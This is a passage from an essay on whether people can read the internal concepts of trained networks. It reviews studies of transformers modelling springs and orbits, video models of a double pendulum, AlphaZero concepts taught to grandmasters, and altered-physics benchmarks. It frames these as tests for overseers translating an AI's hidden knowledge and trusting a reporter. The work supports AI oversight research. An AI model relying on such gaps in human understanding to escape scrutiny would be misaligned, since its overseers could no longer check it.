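This encoding is mildly alien and easy to undo. Someone who suspected that the numbers were mixtures of this kind could separate the angles with three suitable labelled observations. Iten and colleagues recognised the mixtures by plotting the neurons against the angles seen from the Sun, so they already had the right concept. Someone without a hypothesis can still count how many latent neurons SciNet needs. It needed two to describe a qubit (the simplest quantum system) and six for a pair of qubits, which matches quantum theory. But the count doesn't identify the quantities, and Iten and colleagues expected that getting insight from entirely novel representations would remain hard.

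### "Alien physics" in a mass on a spring

SciNet was designed to produce compact variables. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, instead took small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and asked whether they would model a mass on a spring by a known method or by an "alien physics" that people would struggle to decipher. If $x$ is the position of the mass, $v$ its velocity, $\omega_0$ its natural frequency and $\gamma$ the damping, it obeys

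$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega_0^2 & -2\gamma \end{pmatrix}.$$

The transformer receives $x$ and $v$ at equally spaced times and has to predict the next pair, so it must infer the spring's behaviour from the earlier pairs.

Kantamneni and colleagues could not search for every possible method. They listed three that engineers use to solve such equations, and asked of each whether the transformer had learned it. Writing $s_n$ for the pair $(x_n, v_n)$ and $\Delta t$ for the time step, the three are:

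| Method | How it computes the next state | Quantity to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | $s_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\alpha_j s_{n-j} + \sum_{j=-1}^{k}\beta_j A\Delta t\, s_{n-j}$ | $A\Delta t$ |
| Taylor expansion | $s_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{(A\Delta t)^j}{j!}\, s_n$ | $(A\Delta t)^j$ |
| Matrix exponential | $s_{n+1} = e^{A\Delta t} s_n$ | $e^{A\Delta t}$ |

They call the quantity in the last column an intermediate, meaning something a network computes on the way from input to output. To learn how to recognise one, they started with an easier task. A network receives several pairs of numbers related by $y = wx$, then a new $x$, and must supply the new $y$. The obvious intermediate is $w$, but a network can succeed without computing it. Given $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$, it can compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and multiply by $x_2$, or it can compute $x_2/x_1$ and multiply by $y_1$.

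They settled on four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer.
2. Networks that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for most of the variation in some hidden state. If it does, part of the network is devoted to it, which suggests that it has a use.
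4. Researchers can intervene. They overwrite a hidden state with the one that a different value of the intermediate would produce, and the output changes as the method predicts.

They regard decodability and its link with performance as correlational evidence, explained variance as weak causal evidence, and a successful intervention as strong causal evidence. A successful intervention is hard to achieve. In the $y = wx$ task, they trained 25 networks of different sizes and tried to make each behave as if $w$ were 0.5. This worked fully in four networks and partly in five, and failed in sixteen.

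A few of these networks seemed to store $w^2$ instead of $w$. When the researchers intervened on them, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since the two have the same square. A physicist would be unlikely to choose to store the square of a line's slope. The researchers could detect it because they had probed for powers of $w$ as well as $w$ itself.

### What the four criteria found

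For the spring, Kantamneni and colleagues again trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers. Their summary gives one number for each method and criterion. They measure decodability and explained variance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. The last row gives the share of networks that still predicted better than a guess after the intervention.

| Criterion | Spring | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
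|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Undamped | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| | Damped | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Link with performance | Undamped | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| | Damped | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Explained variance | Undamped | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | Damped | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Successful interventions | Undamped | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| | Damped | – | – | – |

For the undamped spring, the matrix exponential does best on every criterion. The researchers replaced a hidden state in each network with one generated from the matrix $e^{A\Delta t}$ alone, and 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always predicting the average of the data, which is a weak baseline. When they generated the hidden state for a different time step, they could also get predictions that suited it.

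The fairly high scores of the other two methods are probably a side effect. Because

$$e^{A\Delta t} = I + A\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}(A\Delta t)^2 + \dots,$$

a network that stores the exponential also stores something correlated with the terms of the other two. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by making artificial hidden states from the exponential alone, and the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real networks. A decodable quantity may therefore play no part in a network's computation.

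They describe the matrix exponential as a numerical method and thought it unlikely that a transformer would use the exact solution, as a physicist would. For the undamped spring, the two are nearly the same thing. With $\theta = \omega_0\Delta t$, the matrix is

$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \frac{1}{\omega_0}\sin\theta \\ -\omega_0\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying by it once gives the textbook solution one time step later. Any network that predicts the next state exactly from the present one must reproduce the effect of this matrix. The interventions add that the networks hold the matrix's entries in a form that people can find and change. So this is a familiar law in a familiar form.

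However, the method had to be on the list for the researchers to find it. An undamped spring also obeys the exact rule

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos\theta\; x_n - x_{n-1},$$

and its velocity obeys the same rule. A network that used it would need only $\cos\theta$, which is also an entry of the matrix exponential. An intervention that supplied the whole matrix would then succeed for the wrong reason. The probe offers some protection, since it would find the cosine but not the sine terms. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

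With damping, the evidence for all three methods is much weaker. Together, they explain less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states. Yet transformers trained on springs that oscillate as they slow down also made good predictions for springs so heavily damped that they never oscillate, which suggests that the network uses something common to both kinds of motion. The researchers think it most likely uses a method not on their list, either known or new. They also suggest that the network may need less precision because the motion dies away, or that damping may give it more varying quantities to encode.

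A difference between the two tasks supports the idea of another method. For the undamped spring, the time step could be as long as a whole cycle, so crude approximations fail. If the weight starts at rest at $x = 1$, a cubic Taylor expansion puts it at about −18.7 one cycle later, when it is back at 1. In the damped task, the steps were at most a thirteenth of a cycle, and over a step of that length the same expansion is off by only about 0.2% for an undamped spring. Many rules would have been accurate enough, so little in training would have favored the textbook one.

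### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The damped spring case leaves open whether the network has an unlisted method or no single method. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this kind of question without looking inside the network. They reasoned that a person who understands a system can draw sensible conclusions from a few new facts about it, so they taught a trained network a small new task and looked at how it applied what it had learned to new cases.

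A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of 1,000 planet positions. It learned to predict the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. Newton's laws determine the next position from the state of the system, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

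Vafa and colleagues then created 100 small datasets, each of which assigned numbers to points on orbits by some simple (linear) function of the state. They trained a copy of the transformer on each dataset $D$ to get a predictor $\hat m_D$, and for pairs of new inputs they measured

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right].$$

This measure is high when the copies consistently give the two inputs similar answers. If the transformer organises orbits by their Newtonian state, the measure should be high for pairs in similar states and low for the rest. The transformer's results were a poor match for those of an "oracle", a model that receives the true state directly. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits whose states were very similar.

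Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the force on each planet, then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It recovered Newton's law, in which force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, from the oracle's predictions. When run on the transformer's predictions, it produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. They conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics.

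Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so these formulas are better read as a sign that there was no simple law to find than as laws the transformer follows. The force test may also be harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions give little information about one of the factors in the force. But a network that had learned the rest of Newton's law should still predict a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas do not contain the distance.

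It is harder to rule out that the transformer had learned a law but encoded it in variables unfamiliar to people. The new tasks were simple functions of Newton's variables, and they might be complicated functions of the transformer's. The transformer would then learn them slowly and generalize in strange ways. But a smooth change of variables keeps nearby states close together, so it would not easily explain why the transformer gave very similar states different answers.

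Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and these results are easier to interpret. When they trained such a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves. The network had enough information about the board to identify legal moves, but it grouped together positions that a player would distinguish. A perfect reporter for such a network might be unable to give the colour of a particular square, because the network didn't need that information to identify legal moves.

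### Kepler's law or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure on orbits depends heavily on how the data is presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers. Bin 3,000 therefore starts out no more closely related to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours.

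It learned this only roughly. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A circular orbit redrawn from the lists breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot reliably compute distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

To see what produces a good map, they trained small networks on sine waves. With $D$ training examples and $V$ bins, the error in the map followed

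$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, increasing the number of bins from 128 to 7,000 requires about a hundred times as much data for an equally good map. The formula comes from small networks, and the researchers found that improvement slows at larger scales.

The simplest fix is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors, which build up as the network predicts one position after another, often until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu's group added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. Networks trained this way outperformed the best networks that used bins.

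Even then, the networks did not represent the force well until the researchers changed the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. They probed for the force and, separately, for the parameters of the ellipse that the planet follows:

| Context length | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

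A network given 100 past positions appears to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, while a network given only two represents the force, as in Newton's account. The longer context also makes predictions more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A network trained for accuracy with no limit on context is therefore likely to learn Kepler's description.

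Liu and colleagues present the short context as a minimal assumption, but it comes close to supplying the answer. If positions are recorded at short intervals $\Delta t$ and the planet has unit mass, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{F}.$$

A network that accurately predicts $\mathbf{r}_{t+1}$ from $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ only needs to compute the force, so a good probe should find the force in the network. The evidence also consists of linear probes. It meets the oscillator study's decodability criterion but includes no intervention.

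Kicking the planet halfway through its orbit would distinguish the two descriptions more clearly. A network that continues an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions should go wrong until most of those positions come from after the kick, whereas a network that computes the force needs only two new positions to predict correctly again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

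Vafa and colleagues take the failure as a sign that accurate prediction need not produce an understanding of mechanics, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to choices that a few general assumptions can correct. Both may be right about their own networks, since Liu and colleagues used simpler data (one planet and a single time interval) and tested what their networks encode rather than how well they learn new tasks.

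A network can predict orbits very accurately using Kepler's description, the parameters of an ellipse, which physicists have used for four centuries. Someone who searches this network only for forces will find the force partly decodable and might conclude that the network contains a garbled version of Newton's law. People translating a network's concepts may therefore mistake a familiar description for an alien one because they didn't think to check for it.

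### Whether separately trained networks agree

How useful a translation of one network is for the next depends partly on how much their encodings vary. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks that differed only in their random starting values. For each physical system, a network learns a single function $S(x, y)$ of position $x$ and velocity $y$. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration by adding up 172 possible terms built from the derivatives of $S$.

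This design includes two standard formulations of mechanics. If $T$ is kinetic energy and $V$ is potential energy, $S$ can be the Hamiltonian $T + V$ or the Lagrangian $T - V$, which give the acceleration as

$$\dot{y} = -S_x \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot{y} = S_{yy}^{-1}\,(S_x - S_{xy}\,y),$$

where subscripts denote derivatives. (The Hamiltonian rule in this form holds when $y$ can serve as the momentum.) The network can also mix any of the other terms.

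Describing an undamped spring takes only the rule $\dot{y} = -x$, yet one network used about 42 significant terms. Although they look like an exotic theory, these terms repeat the same simple law dozens of times. If $S$ is a quadratic function such as $x^2 + y^2 + xy$, its second derivatives are constants, so terms like $S_{xx}x$ and $S_{yy}^{-1}x$ are just multiples of $x$. Fu and colleagues found the repetition by checking which terms rise and fall together, without having to interpret each one.

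They then compared 50 networks on each of four systems. They reduced each network's final layer to its principal component, the direction along which its activity varies most, and found that most pairs of networks were strongly correlated. They concluded that two AI scientists do agree. But the terms in the final layer add up to the predicted acceleration, and all accurate networks predict the same acceleration. Part of the measured agreement may therefore come from the networks' shared predictions rather than from similar ways of computing them.

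More than 90% of the networks trained only on the spring or the pendulum learned something closer to a Hamiltonian. After the researchers added a gravitational orbit, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, the networks shifted to something closer to a Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian account fitted the final layer with an $R^2$ of 0.97, against 0.73 for the Hamiltonian one, though for the relativistic spring both exceeded 0.999. The networks shifted because the data gave velocities instead of the special momenta that Hamilton's equations require, and in the harder systems only the Lagrangian works directly with velocities.

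More systems therefore left fewer possible theories, just as more labels leave fewer possible translators. Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian may be the only accurate family of descriptions within a rich space of theories. But that space contains only theories built from the derivatives of a single function, an idea they took from existing physics. The experiment shows which of the two textbook formulations the networks tend to learn when both are available, but it gives them little opportunity to learn a less familiar one.

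Models that scientists use in practice have more freedom. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas written as text, while others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms. The researchers gave the models the same structures and measured, among other things, whether structures that one model places close together are also close together in another.

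Models of very different designs had significantly aligned representations. The alignment between text-based models and some models that use atomic positions was stronger than the best values reported between language and vision models. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, which the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. Shared training data may also contribute to the alignment, since the researchers found that training data shaped the models' representations more than architecture did.

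These results don't show whether a person could read the shared representation, since 59 models with the same alien encoding would also agree with one another. Agreement would still help a translator, because what she learned from one model might apply to the others.

On unfamiliar inputs, models can also agree because they have lost the same distinctions. When the researchers gave models trained mainly on materials a set of very different molecules, nearly all of the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By some measures, they agreed more than on familiar inputs. An overseer who took agreement between models as a sign of truth would therefore trust them most when their representations were least informative.

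### How often an alien encoding arises by itself

No experiment described here confirmed that a network had learned a complete physical law in variables that people do not use. The confirmed differences from familiar variables are small, such as the squared slope or SciNet's mixtures of angles, and simple algebra converts them back. The best candidate for a larger difference is the damped spring, where the networks predict well but none of the listed methods accounts for much of what they contain.

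This is weak evidence that alien encodings are rare, because almost all of these searches began with a list of familiar quantities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires people to know in advance what to look for. How weak the evidence is depends on how often a search would detect an alien encoding if one were present. If 5% of networks contained one and researchers examined 100 networks, a method that detects 90% of such encodings would have only a 1% chance of finding none. With a method that detects 10%, the chance would be 61%, so finding none would be very little evidence that alien encodings are rare.

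Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting encodings. For example, they could train a network to store an oscillator's state in the form that the amplitude-dependent translator reports, then ask a second team to identify the encoding. None of these studies did this, so their failure to find alien laws does not support any particular estimate of how common such laws are.

The studies suggest that a network is more likely to learn an alien encoding of a simulated system that tolerates many good approximations than of one with a single short, exact solution. Textbook variables appeared when the task or the design allowed few alternatives, as with SciNet's fixed weekly increments, the long time steps of the undamped spring and the context of two positions. When several rules were accurate enough, as with short time steps and long contexts, the networks learned descriptions other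 than the one the researchers had first looked for.

The same freedom also makes it more likely that a network will have no single law, as Vafa and colleagues concluded about the network they trained on orbits. Researchers could start to distinguish these possibilities for the damped spring by training many networks from different starting values and testing whether an intervention that works on one also works on the others after a simple change of variables. If it does, the networks probably share a method that people have yet to identify, and the spring could be used as a translation exercise without modification. If it doesn't, each network may have its own collection of approximations, and experimenters who want a single law unfamiliar to people will probably have to build one in.

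## Whether people can recognise a correct concept they did not have

The researchers who examined networks trained on springs and orbits already knew the laws of motion. They used this knowledge to decide what to look for, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they listed candidate methods for the spring, and to check what they found. An overseer might be unable to do either. If a network relies on a concept that no human has, nobody will have listed it as a candidate, and there will be no known answer to check it against.

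The main objection to practising on physics is that success may show only that people can match a network to an answer they already have. Keeping the equations secret from the people who examine the network prevents this, and their findings can still be checked against the equations afterwards. But they may still find nothing, because it is unclear how well people can learn a concept from a machine when no other person can explain it.

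### Four variables for a double pendulum

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, withheld the usual physical quantities from a network and gave it only video. One of their nine systems was a double pendulum, which is a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The network received 49,152 numbers per frame, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and learned to predict the next two frames from the previous two. (A single frame does not show how fast the arms are moving.)

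The researchers first estimated how many variables are needed to describe the system. They treated the list of numbers in the network's middle layer at each moment of the video as a point in space, and measured the distance to its nearest neighbours. If the points fill a $d$-dimensional region, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Doubling the distance then gives 16 times as many neighbours in four dimensions and 32 times as many in five.

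For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7 variables, according to an announcement by Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the correct answer of four. The nearest whole number would have been five, so even the count depended on some mechanics they already knew. They also got 8 variables for an inflatable "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Nobody knows the right number for these systems, and it is less certain that their variables come in pairs.

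They then trained a second network to compress the middle layer into four numbers and reconstruct it from them. Two of the four corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with linear and angular velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. They still considered the four variables a valid set because the predictions were good. Each time they restarted the program, they got the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

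Another experiment in the same study suggests that the two unmatched variables encode something at least partly familiar, even though they look like part of an alien encoding. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the known quantities from all four variables together, using labels for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. These results are imprecise, but much better than those the same method produced from four-number summaries made with a standard linear technique. The four variables therefore contained information about the velocities, even though no single variable matched a velocity.

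A rotation like the one in the amplitude-dependent translator shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network stores the position $x$ and momentum $p$ of a weight on a spring after rotating them by an angle of $4\pi r$, where $r = \sqrt{x^2 + p^2}$ is the amplitude:

$$V_1 = x\cos(4\pi r) + p\sin(4\pi r), \qquad V_2 = -x\sin(4\pi r) + p\cos(4\pi r).$$

If the amplitudes in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear fit on position and momentum accounts for about 6% of the variation in $V_1$, and the energy accounts for none of it. Someone who compared $V_1$ and $V_2$ with known quantities one at a time would probably give up on both. But $V_1^2 + V_2^2 = r^2$, so anyone who considers them together can calculate the amplitude, undo the rotation and recover $x$ and $p$ exactly.

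The training of Chen and colleagues' networks did not favour the usual variables over a mixture like this one, which may be why each restart gave a different set. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that variables trained without constraints form a highly disorganised space, while a preference for smoothness produces variables that change in a regular way. The two mysterious variables may therefore be arbitrary mixtures of angles and velocities rather than new concepts, although other explanations are possible given errors of 10 degrees.

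This only partly answers the objection. The small network learned the conversion from labelled angles and velocities, and people who had never thought of angular velocity could not have supplied those labels. Chen and colleagues leave translating unfamiliar variables into human physics for future work.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

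They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which means that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, given by a vector $v$. To find one, they start with a chess position and the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero searches before it moves. They compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with inferior lines from the same tree, on the assumption that some concept explains the preference. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those in an inferior line, they solve

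$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. When a plan works by preventing something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because they wanted ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

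Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people already have. On positions they had not used to find the vector, the inequalities held about 92% of the time for a set of standard strategic themes and 76% of the time for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. They also found that pushing AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a theme's vector could help it solve puzzles on that theme.

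Many of the vectors the method produces represent known ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions involving the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

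The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. From each set, they derived basis vectors, which are building blocks that can be added together to approximate other vectors. If $u_i^h$ are the building blocks from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

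$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2.$$

A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

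The novelty filter depends on what people play, which can differ from what they know. If strong players knew an idea but thought it unsound, they would rarely play it, and the filter might classify it as new.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and looked for the best move. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published the scores as percentages without saying which player earned which score. The puzzle counts below are calculated from those percentages.

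| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large only a few per cent of the time. But the difficulty varied, and one player accounts for almost half of the improvement, while the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues report no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions, although they made that comparison for the student network. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting used to the format or to AlphaZero's general style.

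The players' comments are more informative than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking a black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defence, and AlphaZero's plan included a queen sacrifice that would have failed without this weakness. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn helped. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

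The scores could also overstate or understate a player's understanding. One player found AlphaZero's move before studying but overlooked part of the plan behind it, then chose a different move on a later puzzle about the same concept. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it, which was marked wrong.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn. However, the concepts they describe are close to familiar ones. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawns, and the researchers think the novelty is mostly in how AlphaZero combines and weights such ideas. For example, it gives less weight than people do to the value of its pieces and more to space and activity. The grandmasters already had words for all these ideas. The experiment is therefore evidence that experts can learn new uses of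 their concepts from examples, and weaker evidence that they could learn a concept unrelated to any they had.

Chess also makes it easy to tell whether a lesson is worth learning, because the rules are fixed, a strong engine can score any move, and a sceptic can play out the game. Schut and colleagues treated AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who picked up any blind spot it had would have scored higher. The SmartVault's owner cannot mark answers this way, because she needs to find out whether the AI's choice is good.

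### Laws that no textbook contains

Experimenters in physics can change a law as well as hide it. Researchers who test language models have a strong reason to do this, because the training data probably includes the standard equations and their derivations. A model may recognise an equation from its variables without learning much from the data it is given.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) addresses this by rewriting a collection of 100 physics equations in less common mathematical forms. One could, for instance, take Newton's law of gravitation and ask for the distance instead of the force:

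$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad r = \sqrt{\frac{Gm_1m_2}{F}}.$$

According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 111 of the benchmark's 239 problems are rewritten equations. The rest combine known scientific terms with invented ones. The benchmark's makers checked that a computer could solve these equations, used a language model to judge whether they were new, and had experts judge whether they were plausible.

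A rewritten equation is still the same law. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark, cautions that such equations can keep recognisable algebraic patterns and that the problem descriptions give useful hints. A good result on these equations is therefore only moderate evidence that a system can find a law it has never encountered.

NewtonBench (Zheng et al., 2026) alters well-known physical laws while keeping the units consistent. For example, gravity could weaken with the cube of the distance, with the units of $G$ changed to fit. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In each task, a language model chooses experiments, sees the results and proposes an equation. In the harder tasks, the altered law is one part of a larger system.

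*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses NewtonBench with two measures of success. For the first, a language model judges whether the proposed law is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. The second is the error in the proposed law's predictions $\hat y_i$ for $N = 5{,}000$ new inputs with true values $y_i$:

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log(\hat{y}_i + 1) - \log(y_i + 1)\big]^2}.$$

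These measures can disagree. The force that returns a pendulum to the centre is proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle. A law that uses $\theta$ instead is off by only about 0.5% at 10 degrees, so it predicts small swings well but is not equivalent to the true law. A law that uses $\sin\theta$ with a constant twice as large as it should be is equivalent by the first measure but predicts badly.

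NewtonBench also leaves out a difficulty that Chen and colleagues faced, because the solver already knows which variables matter in each task, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) similarly says that recent interactive benchmarks leave the conceptual part of discovery "largely unprobed". In its own test, language models place particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces, observe noisy trajectories and revise their guesses about the law.

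*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a useful control. Its first scene, a room with three balls and a decorative grey tile, follows ordinary physics, and each of the next fourteen scenes changes one law. The ordinary room can expose a solver that reports strange physics everywhere or assumes the tile must do something.

### A blind test with human interpreters

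All these benchmarks test language models, and the models examine a physical system or data from it instead of the inside of another network. The studies of people leave a different gap:

| Study | Who interprets | What they examine | What they know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Researchers | The inside of a network | The law and the variables |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers | The inside of a network | The law and the usual variables |
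| Schut and colleagues | Grandmasters | AlphaZero's moves and calculations | The rules, but not the best moves |
| NewtonBench | Language models | Results of experiments | The variables, but not the altered law |

None of the studies in the table asks people to work out an altered physical law from a network that has learned it. If one team invented the law and trained the network, a second team could not succeed by remembering a textbook. Before seeing the answer, the second team would have to state what each variable means and predict how changing it would affect the output.

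The first team should also include some networks that have learned no general law, such as one that has memorised a table of cases. If the interpreters find an elegant law in one of these, they have read it into the network. Studies that include only networks known to contain a law cannot measure how often this happens.

A blind test could also check whether the right correspondence would be obvious once somebody found it, as Christiano and colleagues hope. The first team could offer four translations of each network, one correct and three wrong ones that agree with it in every labelled case, as the amplitude-dependent translator did for small swings. The interpreters could run the network on new inputs and change its variables before choosing. Someone guessing would choose correctly for 10 or more of 20 networks only about 1.4% of the time. The interpreters should state how confident they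 are in each choice. If they often feel certain about wrong translations, the feeling that a correspondence is obvious would be a poor signal for training a reporter.

Interpreters who cannot name a variable might still learn to use it. The first team could show them examples, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters, and then ask them to predict new cases. A comparison group that studied random examples would show how much of any improvement came from practice alone.

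Even this test would not fully reproduce the overseer's problem, because the people who invent a law have a concept of it. They can get closer to that problem by inventing simple rules with complicated consequences. For example, someone can write down the rules of the game of life without foreseeing gliders. A network trained on a new game of this kind might represent a pattern that neither team had thought of, and the first team could still use the rules to check whether the pattern occurs and what it does.

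### Checking a result without understanding it

People may not need to understand a concept if they can check the results that depend on it. Chen and colleagues trusted their four variables because the predictions were good, even though they could not work out what two of the variables meant. Mathematicians can check results more strictly by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean and having a computer verify every step.

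On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

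A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results. Checking the statement is a small translation problem, and people can attempt it only because they know what the original problem means.

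The explanation that accompanies a Lean proof may also differ from it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that

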